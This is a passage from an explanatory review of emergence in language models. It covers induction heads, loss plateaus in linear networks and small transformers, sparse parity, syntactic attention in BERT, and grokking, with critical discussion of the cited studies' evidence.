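As evidence for the circuit hypothesis, Hu and colleagues fitted a smooth blend of two lines to the curves, and it matched them better than a single line did. But the blend has four adjustable constants to a line's two, so with at most seven models per curve, it would probably have matched better whatever the cause. They fitted the blend after seeing the data, did not use it to forecast a held-out model, and did not look for the two circuits inside the networks. They acknowledge that their test of the hypothesis is superficial.

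Lucky guesses could also produce acceleration. Suppose small models pass once in 1,000 attempts just by writing something of the right form. F stays flat until real ability produces more passes than luck, then falls at its normal rate. Mathematically, guessing is a circuit with an exponent of zero. Hu and colleagues found this problem in Emoji Movie and removed 9 of its 50 questions because the film titles were common words, such as "It", that models of any size could produce by accident. They describe no similar filtering for the unnatural tasks, though some of those also leave room for luck. On Dates, for example, a model that has learned the format but not the order of year, month and day has only six orders to choose from.

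Training length is another possible cause of the acceleration. The smallest model trained on 0.7 billion tokens in about 2,200 steps, and the largest on 49 billion in 8,900. All eight tasks depend on picking up a pattern from the prompt. If the circuits that do this develop partway through training, the smallest models may not have trained long enough to develop them. The acceleration would then be real, but it would reflect how long each model trained as well as its size.

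### Has anyone found it again?

No later study seems to have repeated these measurements on the unnatural tasks or tested for acceleration with a separate curve for each question. Much of the research on repeated sampling keeps the model fixed and measures how pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, grows with k.

That research does show how much averaging can change a curve. On a single question with pass rate P, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − P)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. Yet across a whole benchmark, the negative logarithm of the average success rate often falls only as a power law in k. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found both patterns in the same data, from Pythia models attempting 128 competition maths problems.

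This happens because a few very hard questions dominate the average once the model has solved the rest. If every question has a pass rate of 0.5, only 0.1 percent remain unsolved after 10 attempts. If pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is still 0.5, but 9 percent remain unsolved. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law only when the distribution of pass rates has a power-law tail near zero. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same link between hard questions and the power law. This supports the general objection about averaging, but it doesn't show that averaging caused the bend in Hu and colleagues' curves, which have model size on the horizontal axis.

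Other researchers have tried to measure rare successes with fewer samples. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) predicts success over as many as 1,000 attempts from roughly 1 to 100 samples per problem, and checks the predictions against 10,000 separate samples per problem. A method like this could make it practical to repeat PassUntil with more questions and more training runs.

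The closest later study across model sizes is by Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*. They tested eight sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at several points in training, on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from the competition set. They fitted this formula, in which C is training compute:

−ln(pass@k) = E + a·C^(−b), with E ≥ 0

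F is a straight line if E is zero and flattens if E is positive. The formula cannot produce a concave curve, so the study doesn't test for acceleration, but accelerating data would push the fitted value of E down to zero. For single attempts at GSM8K, E is about 2, which implies a ceiling of 14 percent even with unlimited compute, so improvement there seems to slow down. However, Pythia is so weak at GSM8K that much of the curve may describe lucky answers. For 100 or more attempts, E does fall to about zero, which is consistent with either a straight line or an acceleration.

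The same study offers some support for Hu and colleagues' use of loss on hard questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues related pass rates to the probability of a reference solution, the fitted constants stayed stable even when the fit used only models trained with about 100,000 times less compute than the largest. The constants in the formula based on compute became stable only once the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the largest model's compute. But the two methods' forecasts were about equally accurate overall.

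Results from larger models give some support to the task scaling law itself. Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted the same law to 12 benchmarks, with compute in place of model size. Forecasts for models with up to 6.7 times the compute of any in the fit had an average error of 2.0 percentage points, with the largest error, 5.6 points, on GSM8K. A formula with one break did slightly worse on average but better on 6 of the 12 benchmarks, so the results don't clearly favor the straight line. Because low scores were noisy, they also left out all results less than 5 points above chance, so their fits don't cover the tiny pass rates at which Hu and colleagues began to see curves bend.

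The best later hint of an acceleration comes from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They used Delphi, an open series of models at twelve training budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 operations, with three training runs at every budget except the largest. The largest model solved 25.9 percent of GSM8K problems. An S-shaped curve fitted to models with up to 10^20 operations underestimated this by 13 points, and including models with up to 10^22 operations reduced the error only to 12. (The caption of the paper's opening figure describes this baseline forecast as too high, which contradicts the abstract and the main text.)

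If accuracy had followed the task scaling law, which is not an S-curve, an S-curve fitted to weak models should have overestimated stronger ones. For example, an S-curve through models 1 and 2 in the halving table predicts a pass rate of 50 percent for model 3, whose true pass rate is 6 percent. The fitted curve instead underestimated the largest Delphi model, which points towards acceleration. Guessing could also explain the underestimate, because lucky answers could keep accuracy flat among the small models and make the fitted curve too shallow.

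The rise was also predictable with better measurements. Van Adrichem and colleagues made GSM8K easier by degrees, either by showing the model part of a worked solution or by mixing its next-token scores with those of a stronger model. Even weak models then scored above zero. With the mixing method, a curve fitted jointly to compute and the amount of help predicted the largest model's unaided score to within 3 points, using only models with up to 10^20 operations. Hu and colleagues had warned that accelerated emergence is hard to predict from small models. On this benchmark, data from small models did allow a good forecast, but their unaided scores alone were not enough.

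## What happens to the training loss when induction heads form?

Unlike a pass rate, the training loss doesn't depend on a test or a rule for marking answers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes a short period early in training when this loss falls unusually fast. This happened in the paper's language models of every size, except those with only one layer. In the same period, the models develop induction heads, which continue phrases that have already appeared in the text.

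### How two attention heads continue a repeated phrase

A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in its input and updates these vectors layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately.

An attention head computes a query for the current token and a key for that token and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to that key's token. The head then adds information from the tokens with the most weight to the current token's vector.

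Take the text "Ada Lovelace wrote to Babbage, and Ada", with each word as one token. Two heads in different layers are enough to predict that "Lovelace" comes next:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each word to the word before it. At "Lovelace", it records that the previous word was "Ada".
2. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second "Ada" matches words that follow an "Ada". The key at "Lovelace" fits because of the information that the first head left there.
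3. The induction head copies "Lovelace" from that position, which raises its probability as the next word.

The same circuit completes any sequence [A][B] ... [A] with [B], even if the pair never occurred in the training data. An ordinary one-layer transformer can't form this circuit, because the second head needs the first head's output. Olsson and colleagues gave each model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. They classed a head as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time and made that token more probable.

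### A bump in the loss curve

The researchers analysed 34 transformers, with one training run for each. Some were small, with one to six layers, and others had from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. They also ran more than 50,000 ablations, tests in which they removed an attention head and measured the effect. By in-context learning they meant the help that earlier text gives a model in predicting later text, which they measured with this score:

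in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

The score is the loss at token 500 minus the loss at token 50, averaged over many passages, so it is negative when the model predicts the later token better. Early in training, the loss at token 500 was less than 0.15 nats below the loss at token 50 (a nat is the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms). From roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, or 1 to 3 billion in the small models, the gap grew to about 0.4 nats, and then it stayed about the same. A gap of 0.4 nats means the correct token's probability is typically 1.5 times as high at token 500 as at token 50.

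The training loss curve has a visible bump in the same period. The curve otherwise flattens steadily, but here the loss falls faster for a while before the curve flattens again. In the one-layer models, there is no bump, no induction heads form and the score barely changes.

The bump matters to the dispute about emergence because it appears in the training loss, with no benchmark involved. The argument that capability jumps are artifacts of the metric starts from a smooth loss, but the loss itself changes pace when induction heads form. This doesn't contradict the scaling laws fitted to finished models, because in large models the bump occurs in the first 1 to 2 percent of training.

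The change is visible in the average loss because repetition is common in ordinary text. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* that 31.7 percent of the tokens in their training data completed a pair that had already appeared in the same context. If the loss on those tokens fell by 0.3 nats, the average would fall by about 0.1 nats. Learning arithmetic would barely change the average because it affects far fewer tokens.

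The data track the change more closely in small models than in larger ones. Olsson and colleagues saved a checkpoint of each small model about every 50 million tokens, or around 40 checkpoints within the 1-to-3-billion-token window. For the larger models, the interval between checkpoints doubled each time. Most of those models have one checkpoint at 2.1 billion tokens and the next at about 4.3 billion, so the data can't show whether the score changed suddenly or gradually in between.

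The choice of tokens 50 and 500 is arbitrary, but other positions gave similar results. Surprisingly, the final score is about the same in a tiny two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. Large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, so they already predict token 50 better. Lowering the loss by another 0.4 nats from there is probably harder, so models with equal scores may differ in ability.

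### Do the heads cause the change?

The most widely available evidence is that induction heads appear in the same window as the improvement in the score, in both small and large models. The changes in individual predictions are further evidence. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models become much better at completing a repeated "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter" on its first appearance. "Dursley" followed both earlier uses of "Mrs", so a head that copies earlier continuations would wrongly predict "Dursley" again.

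But Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that both changes could have a common cause, such as the model learning to combine layers in general. The training schedule is another possible cause, because the small models' learning rate rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the window. The schedule can't be sufficient on its own, though, because the one-layer models had the same schedule and didn't change.

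The researchers therefore altered the architecture to make induction heads easier to build. In their "smeared key" models, each head blends a token's key with the key of the token before it:

new key at position j = s · (key at j) + (1 − s) · (key at j − 1)

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, the key at "Lovelace" can now contain information about "Ada" without help from a previous-token head, so one layer is enough. One-layer models with smeared keys went through the change, and two-layer models with smeared keys went through it earlier than usual. This intervention affects how the heads form. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model now relies on it, not that the ability developed because the head formed. However, the researchers present results only for one-layer and two-layer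 models, and smeared keys could also help with other computations that use the previous token.

Ablation gives the strongest evidence about what the heads do once they exist. In small models without MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning score comes from induction heads. In models with MLPs, the result is harder to interpret because heads and MLPs can work together. There are no such ablations for the full-scale models. The researchers rate their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as follows:

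| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and score change together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Smeared keys shift the change | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing heads lowers the score | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None |

Ablations in other models give mixed results. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the strongest induction head from small open models. This significantly reduced copying in three of them but had a weak or insignificant effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer had at least as large an effect as removing the head.

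Şahin and colleagues tested the cause of the loss bump more directly by removing the incentive to copy. They trained models with 1 billion parameters and left out of the loss every token that a model could predict by copying what followed an earlier matching token. With this method, called HAPAX, the usual abrupt change did not appear. After 5,000 steps, the HAPAX model could continue a repeated random sequence 13.3 percent of the time, compared with 93.7 percent for a normally trained model. The number of missing tokens can't explain the difference, because a third model, for which they left out the same number at random, scored 93.5 percent.

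This is good causal evidence that the benefit of copying produces the drop in loss, at a scale where Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlations. It doesn't completely isolate the effect of the heads, because the intervention changes what the whole network learns. The main comparison also uses one seed per training method, although Şahin and colleagues ran two extra seeds and found similar trends at 2.8 billion parameters.

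### Three parts that must work together

Even if copying is useful, that doesn't explain why the model learns it so suddenly. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied this sudden learning in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, using two-layer transformers without MLPs. Each training sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a query image of one of the two characters. The labels were random in every sequence, so the model could not memorise them and had to find the matching character in the context.

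The loss first settled at about 0.69, the value for giving equal probability to the two labels in the context. Accuracy at that point was 50 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing among all five possible labels. Then the loss fell abruptly to almost zero as induction heads formed, and accuracy rose to 99.99 percent.

The researchers used a method they call clamping to find out what had kept the loss high. They supplied the correct output of one part of the circuit from the start of training and let the network learn the rest. This separated the circuit into three parts: carrying information forward from the previous token, matching the query to the right key, and copying the label to the output.

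| What the network still had to learn | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|
| All three parts | Long plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 training steps |
| Matching and copying | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| Carrying information forward and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| Matching only | Close to a smooth exponential fall |
| Copying only | Smooth exponential fall |

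The sudden drop in loss thus came from learning several parts together, although the model could learn either matching or copying alone gradually. Adding more kinds of characters slowed down matching but not copying, while adding more labels slowed down copying but not matching, so either change delayed the drop for the whole circuit.

Singh and colleagues found that several induction heads did overlapping work. Removing the strongest one reduced accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, but that head alone reached about 98 percent accuracy when they switched off all the others in its layer. Removing one head can therefore make induction heads look unimportant when others can take over. This could explain some of the weak results in GPT-2.

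Their setting is far simpler than language modelling. The network had little to learn except this circuit, whereas a language model learns grammar, facts and word frequencies at the same time. The experiment shows how a smooth change in each part can produce a sudden drop in the loss, but it doesn't establish that the same three parts determine how fast the circuit forms in a model with billions of parameters.

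### Predicting when the heads form

If the timing of the change depends on the training set-up, it may be possible to predict it before training begins. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula to 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

U is the number of training updates before induction heads begin to form, B is the batch size (sequences per update), and C is the context size (tokens per sequence). To find U in each run, the researchers tracked the best head's performance on repeated random sequences, fitted three straight segments to the curve, and took the end of the first, nearly flat segment.

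The formula gives about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens, for a batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens each. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by 23 percent but increases the number of tokens by 55 percent, because each update uses twice as many. Model size isn't in the formula because it had no statistically significant effect.

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens have a correlation of 0.986, which makes the formula look more accurate than it is. Both numbers are a count of updates (U) multiplied by the tokens per update (B · C), which ranged from about 500 to 2 million. That shared factor would produce a high correlation even if the predictions of U were mediocre. A better test is to predict U itself for models left out of the fit. In five such tests, the formula explained between 77 and 93 percent of the variance, which is still a strong result.

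The formula's individual predictions can be well off. For a batch size of 128 and a context of 1,024 tokens, it predicts about 1,300 updates, but the average over three seeds was about 970. It may also fail outside the range of the data. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models on about 1 million tokens per update, in sequences of 8,192 tokens. The formula predicts that heads start to form after about 0.4 billion tokens with these settings, but the change began at around 1 billion. Their sequences were four times as long as any used in the fit, and the slow increase in the learning rate may have added to the delay.

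The data affect whether the heads form at all. Aoyama and colleagues measured how often a token returned within a sequence (its frequency) and how often the token that followed it was the same as before (its reliability). They trained 60 models on text with different combinations of the two and fitted a boundary for the formation of induction heads:

reliability = 0.156 · frequency^(−0.378)

The boundary is at a reliability of about 0.20 when the frequency is 0.5, and about 0.37 when the frequency is 0.1. At a reliability of 0.1, no heads formed at any tested frequency. In natural text, reducing the share of passages with repeated pairs slowed the heads' development once they had started forming, but did not significantly change when they started.

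Longer contexts can speed up or slow down the formation of induction heads. In natural text, they bring more tokens and more repetition into each update, so the heads form after fewer updates. In a minimal model, however, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the time to formation grew with the square of the context length. Aoyama and colleagues explain a similar conflict with earlier research by the fact that a longer context also adds distractors, which make the right token harder to find. Their formula therefore applies to a particular kind of language-model training and isn't a general law for induction heads.

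The sudden change doesn't seem to require an abrupt shift in the data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimated which training samples contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over training. The heads still developed when the researchers masked 95 percent of the samples in a 100-step window around the transition. This suggests that the effects of many ordinary examples build up before the heads become visible.

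### The same stage at every model size

The loss bump shows abrupt learning in a continuous metric, but induction heads are not an emergent ability. Both a four-layer model with 13 million parameters and a 40-layer model with 13 billion develop them, so a plot of finished models against size would show no jump among those with two or more layers. The plot could show an apparent jump if training ended before the change for some of the models.

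Training length was one possible explanation for the accelerating pass rates that Hu and colleagues found on tasks with worked examples. Their smallest model trained for about 2,200 steps of roughly 320,000 tokens each. For context lengths from 512 to 4,096 tokens, Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that induction heads start to form after about 650 to 1,100 steps. Even the smallest model probably had them, so a lack of induction heads is unlikely to have caused the acceleration. Other circuits that develop later could still have been missing.

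*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examines whether models go through similar stages in their predictions more generally. The study covers 1,418 checkpoints of transformers and two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. It compares each model's probability for a word with the word's overall frequency, its probability after the preceding four words in the training data, and its similarity in meaning to the context.

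Every model went through the same three phases. At first, predictions depended more and more on how common a word is. Next, they depended less on word frequency and more on longer sequences of words. In the last phase, these influences started to stabilise. The patterns were nearly identical among the models trained with several seeds, though the timing differed between model families. Larger Pythia models generally entered the phases earlier than smaller ones, while in a family based on GPT-2, larger models generally entered them later.

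This is strong evidence for a common order of learning, but only indirect evidence about the bump. Michaelov and colleagues did not measure induction heads or look for sudden drops in the loss, and what they call a phase can be gradual. Their Mamba and RWKV models were also small, with 130 million and 169 million parameters, and were trained on only about 2 billion tokens.

### How much in-context learning do these heads explain?

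Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models, but called their evidence preliminary and indirect. They showed that some induction heads do more than copy text literally. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head helped translate between English, French and German. Another matched lines that followed the same pattern, such as a month and an animal, even when the words differed. It gave about 65 percent of its attention to the correct positions.

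Later research separates two meanings of in-context learning that this proposal combined. One is the lower loss on later tokens, which the in-context learning score measures. The other is few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task from a few examples in its prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task the examples demonstrate. If the examples pair countries with their capitals, for instance, these heads help the model give the capital of a new country.

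Removing induction heads or function-vector heads from 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters showed that few-shot accuracy depended mainly on function-vector heads. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, as long as the strongest function-vector heads remained. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500, though the gap narrowed as models got larger.

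Induction heads may still help models develop these skills. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads behaved like induction heads earlier in training, while no head changed in the other direction. They suggest that learning the simpler induction mechanism makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn. This evidence comes from observing normal training runs, so it doesn't show that the induction stage is necessary.

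Şahin and colleagues tested that idea by giving the HAPAX models 34 tasks that required more than copying, including translation and naming capitals. Average accuracy was 19.5 percent, close to the normally trained model's 20.6 percent. In some tasks, the correct answer could also appear among the worked examples, which rewards copying. When the researchers excluded such examples, the HAPAX model scored 22.1 percent and the normal model 15.1 percent. Both models began to improve at similar points in training.

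So models can learn these tasks without the abrupt change, and with much weaker copying. But some copying remained. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy on repeated random sequences was 66 percent lower than the normal model's, so weak induction heads may still have helped. A stricter version of the intervention reduced this accuracy by 89 percent, and its few-shot results were more mixed.

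The researchers also recalculated the in-context learning score using only tokens that a model could not predict by copying. On those tokens, even the normally trained model showed no sudden change.

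## Why would steady training produce a sudden drop in loss?

Training changes a network's parameters in small steps, each meant to lower the loss, so it isn't obvious why the loss should barely move for a long time and then fall quickly. Singh and colleagues' experiments on induction heads suggest that this happens when a network has to learn several parts together. The same pattern occurs in a network with only two weights.

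### Two weights whose product must be 1

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, analysed linear networks, whose layers only multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results. In the simplest case, the network multiplies a number by a weight a and then by a weight b, and the correct output is the original number. The product s = ab therefore has to reach 1, and the loss is:

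loss = ½(1 − ab)²

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would lower the loss. With very small steps, this gives:

da/dt = b(1 − ab)

db/dt = a(1 − ab)

Here t is training time, the number of steps multiplied by their size. Each weight moves at a speed proportional to the other weight. While b is close to zero, a change in a has almost no effect on the output, so a hardly moves, and the reverse is true for b. If both weights start at the same value, the two equations combine into one:

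ds/dt = 2s(1 − s)

The product then takes time ½ · ln[s₁(1 − s₀) / (s₀(1 − s₁))] to go from s₀ to s₁. The table shows a run in which both weights start at 0.01.

| Time | Each weight | Product s | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.500 |
| 1.2 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 2.3 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.490 |
| 3.5 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.405 |
| 4.6 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 5.7 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.005 |

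The product s takes 3.5 time units to reach 0.1, and in that time the loss falls only from 0.50 to 0.405. After another 2.2 time units, s reaches 0.9 and the loss is 0.005. The training rule and the data stay the same throughout. Early on, s grows tenfold every 1.2 time units, but the loss barely changes because it depends on 1 − s, which is close to 1 whether s is 0.0001 or 0.01.

The plateau occurs because a and b are useful only together. If b is fixed at 1 and only a has to be learned, the plateau disappears and the loss falls fastest at the start.

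Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateau but not the drop. If both weights start at 0.001, the product takes 5.8 time units to reach 0.1 and still takes 2.2 more to reach 0.9. Adding a third weight lengthens the plateau much more. If three weights each start at 0.01, the product takes about 98 time units to reach 0.1 and only 2 more to reach 0.9.

### From two weights to real networks

Saxe and colleagues showed that in larger linear networks, from suitable starting weights, the problem splits into separate relations between inputs and outputs. The network learns each relation along the same S-shaped curve, at a speed proportional to the relation's strength. It learns strong relations first, so the loss can fall in several steps with plateaus between them. The formulas for these curves also roughly matched simulations of a nonlinear network on one task, though the researchers warn that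 the match probably depends on the task.

When both weights are zero, the loss has no slope in any direction, although it is far from its minimum. This point is called a saddle. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) describes the same situation in deeper, nonlinear networks. Very small starting weights put the network near a saddle, where it stays until training moves it away and the loss drops. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), researchers have proved that plateaus and drops alternate in some linear networks and in some two-layer nonlinear networks with particular training data. Nobody has proved this for the whole training of deeper networks, so the two-weight model is an analogy for language models.

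The plateau also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with spectral gradient descent, an idealised version of the newer Muon optimiser. In two-layer linear networks, gradient descent learns one component at a time and must escape a saddle for each, while spectral gradient descent doesn't pass through these saddles. In a network with only two weights, the spectral rule makes each weight grow at a constant speed, however small its gradient. The product of the weights then takes 0.3 time units to reach 0.1 and another 0.6 to reach 0.9, so there is no long plateau.

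Small gradients can't be the only cause of plateaus in transformer training. Most transformers are trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Adam would remove most of the plateau in the two-weight model, yet transformers trained with it still have plateaus. In a network with many weights, the useful part of the gradient may also be hard to distinguish from random differences between batches of data.

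### A task in which part of the answer is worth nothing

Sparse parity is a task with this second difficulty. The input is a string of n random bits, and the label is the parity (odd or even) of the number of ones among k secret bits. A network that uses all but one of the secret bits still gets only half the answers right, because the missing bit reverses the answer half the time. With 50 bits, three of them secret, there are 19,600 possible sets, and a set containing two of the secret bits predicts no better than a set containing none.

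Barak, Edelman and colleagues (*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, 2022) trained 15 kinds of small network on strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits with two, three or four secret bits. They drew new examples at every step, so memorising old ones couldn't help. For every combination of settings, at least one of four learning rates led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least five of 25 runs. Almost all kinds of network made no visible progress for a long time, then their error fell rapidly.

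In wide two-layer networks whose hidden units raise their input to the power k, the error fell in roughly a straight line from the beginning. So even a task that gives no credit for partial answers doesn't always produce a plateau.

Random search, in which the network changes at random until it happens to find the secret bits, probably doesn't explain the others. It would produce many early successes, but in a million runs, Barak and colleagues saw none finish much sooner than usual. Runs that started from the same weights also took similar amounts of time, even when trained on different examples.

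Their theory gives a better explanation. At certain starting weights, the average gradient is slightly larger for the secret bits than for the others. With n bits, k of them secret, the difference is on the order of n^(−(k−1)/2), which is 1/n when k = 3. Detecting it takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples, or 2,500 when n = 50 and k = 3, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Training adds up this weak signal over many steps.

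The researchers also proved that a plateau occurs in a special network that multiplies k sums, each computed from its own group of n/k bits. With three or more groups, the network's error is at least 49 percent for nearly all of its training time. The remaining share of the time is at most of the order of (n/k)^(1 − k/2), so with four groups, making each group ten times larger reduces this bound tenfold. The proof covers idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no random variation, so this network doesn't need noise to produce a sudden drop.

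### What holds small transformers back

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) looked for the part of a transformer that delays the drop in loss. In their main task, the model reads 16 numbers, copies the first, and then gives the sum of each pair of neighbours. The sums wrap around at 17, as hours on a clock do at 12. The model has one layer and one attention head and trains on 256 new sequences at each step. Its loss plateaus and then falls suddenly.

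The model is still learning during the plateau. It soon learns to copy the first number, the easy part of the task. It also starts to repeat itself, and within about 50 steps, roughly 80 percent of its output numbers match the next one. Meanwhile, the share of attention on the correct input positions is already rising. It goes from near 0 to near 0.8 over training, more gradually than the loss falls.

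To test whether attention controls the length of the plateau, Gopalani and Hu changed it during training. Multiplying the attention on the correct positions by 10 from the first step led to faster learning, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 led to a much longer plateau. They also copied parts of a trained model into a new one and trained the rest:

| Parts copied from the trained model | Result |
|---|---|
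| Attention and embeddings (the vectors that represent the inputs) | Much faster learning, with no significant plateau |
| Multilayer perceptron | Significant plateau remains |
| Embeddings and output layer | Significant plateau remains |

In the two-weight model, fixing either weight removes the plateau. In Gopalani and Hu's model, only fixing the attention does. They leave open why attention is slow to learn. A likely reason, which they did not test, is that the attention layer itself multiplies several weight matrices together, so it still contains parts that are useful only in combination.

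In another of their tasks, the model only has to repeat the first number 16 times. The loss falls without a noticeable plateau, but accuracy still has a short one. On the sums, both loss and accuracy plateau. A metric artifact can therefore explain the flat accuracy in the repetition task, but not the flat loss on the sums.

The evidence from large models is limited. Gopalani and Hu measured how similar a model's internal vectors are at different positions in its output, because these vectors become almost parallel during the plateau. In four Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the similarity rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, it was 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. Large models therefore show one sign that accompanies a plateau in small ones, but these measurements don't show that learning attention causes any particular drop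 in their loss.

### Grammar in BERT

Another case is BERT, a larger language model trained on ordinary text to fill in hidden words using the words on both sides. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained a 12-layer version on Wikipedia and a collection of books, using three random seeds. In all three runs, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps.

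As the drop began, some attention heads started to focus on words with a direct grammatical link to the current one. For example, to predict "nests" in the phrase "builds ugly nests", one head may attend to "ugly" and another to "builds". Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. They measured it by how often the best head for each grammatical relation picked out the right word.

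This score rose abruptly and then levelled off while the loss was still falling. Scores on BLiMP, a grammar test, rose sharply next. Each BLiMP question is a pair of sentences, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and the same sentence with "himself", and the model should give the acceptable one a higher probability.

Both scores depend on a threshold, so the researchers also measured the amount of attention on the right word and the relative probability of the right sentence. The changes were still sharp. They were also sharp when plotted against how far the weights had moved instead of the number of steps, so the optimiser suddenly taking larger steps can't explain them.

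The researchers then added a term to the training loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically linked words. The table gives the word-prediction loss, excluding that term. Random guessing scores 50 percent on BLiMP.

| Treatment of the structure | Loss at 100,000 steps | BLiMP | Loss at 300,000 steps | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
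| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

With a permanent penalty, neither the abrupt rise in structure nor the usual sharp rise in grammar scores occurred. The loss still had a break, but it came at about 6,000 steps, and the loss fell more gradually afterwards. Chen and colleagues found signs that this model relied more on distant words. The brief penalty gave a small advantage at 100,000 steps, which had disappeared by 300,000. But if the researchers kept the penalty too long, the model could no longer make the usual abrupt change after they removed it.

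This is good evidence that the attention pattern, or something closely tied to it, contributes to the normal drop. It is weaker evidence about grammar in particular, because grammatically linked words are often close together. The penalty therefore also discourages attention to nearby words, which are useful for many other reasons. Rewarding the structure raised the loss, so more of it isn't always better. Across 25 published BERT runs, models with more of this structure did not have a lower loss or better grammar scores.

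Chen and colleagues also didn't separate the change into parts, the way Singh and colleagues did for induction heads, so we don't know whether the change was sudden because several parts had to work together. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that better optimiser settings or a different architecture might make such abrupt changes disappear.

### Grokking is a drop in a different loss

In parity learning and the small transformers, every example is new, so training loss and test loss are practically the same. In grokking, the network trains repeatedly on a small, fixed set, and the test loss drops suddenly, long after the training loss has fallen. Grokking therefore shows that a continuous metric can change abruptly, but it isn't evidence of sudden drops in the training loss.

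Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe the best-understood case in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112, with sums wrapping around to 0 at 113. The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 passes. It quickly got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about the 10,000th pass, then rose to nearly 100 percent.

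The researchers worked out how the finished network adds two numbers. It represents each number as a position on a circle and adds the angles, like adding hours on a clock face. It does this at five frequencies, that is, at five different rates of going around the circle, and only the correct answer fits all five well.

Knowing this, they could split the network's output into two parts. They calculated the loss with only the five frequencies left in, which measures how well the general method works alone, and again with those frequencies taken out, which measures how well the network does without it. Both losses changed continuously before the test accuracy rose.

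Nanda and colleagues divide training into three phases. The network first memorises the training pairs, then builds the general method while keeping what it memorised, and finally loses the memorised part because of weight decay, a pressure towards smaller weights. Performance on the test pairs improves suddenly in the third phase, after the general method is already in place.

Later research partly supports this picture. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a theory of competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned to generalise loses that ability. But *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists several other theories of grokking, including explanations based on the size of the weights and on a late change in how the network learns features.

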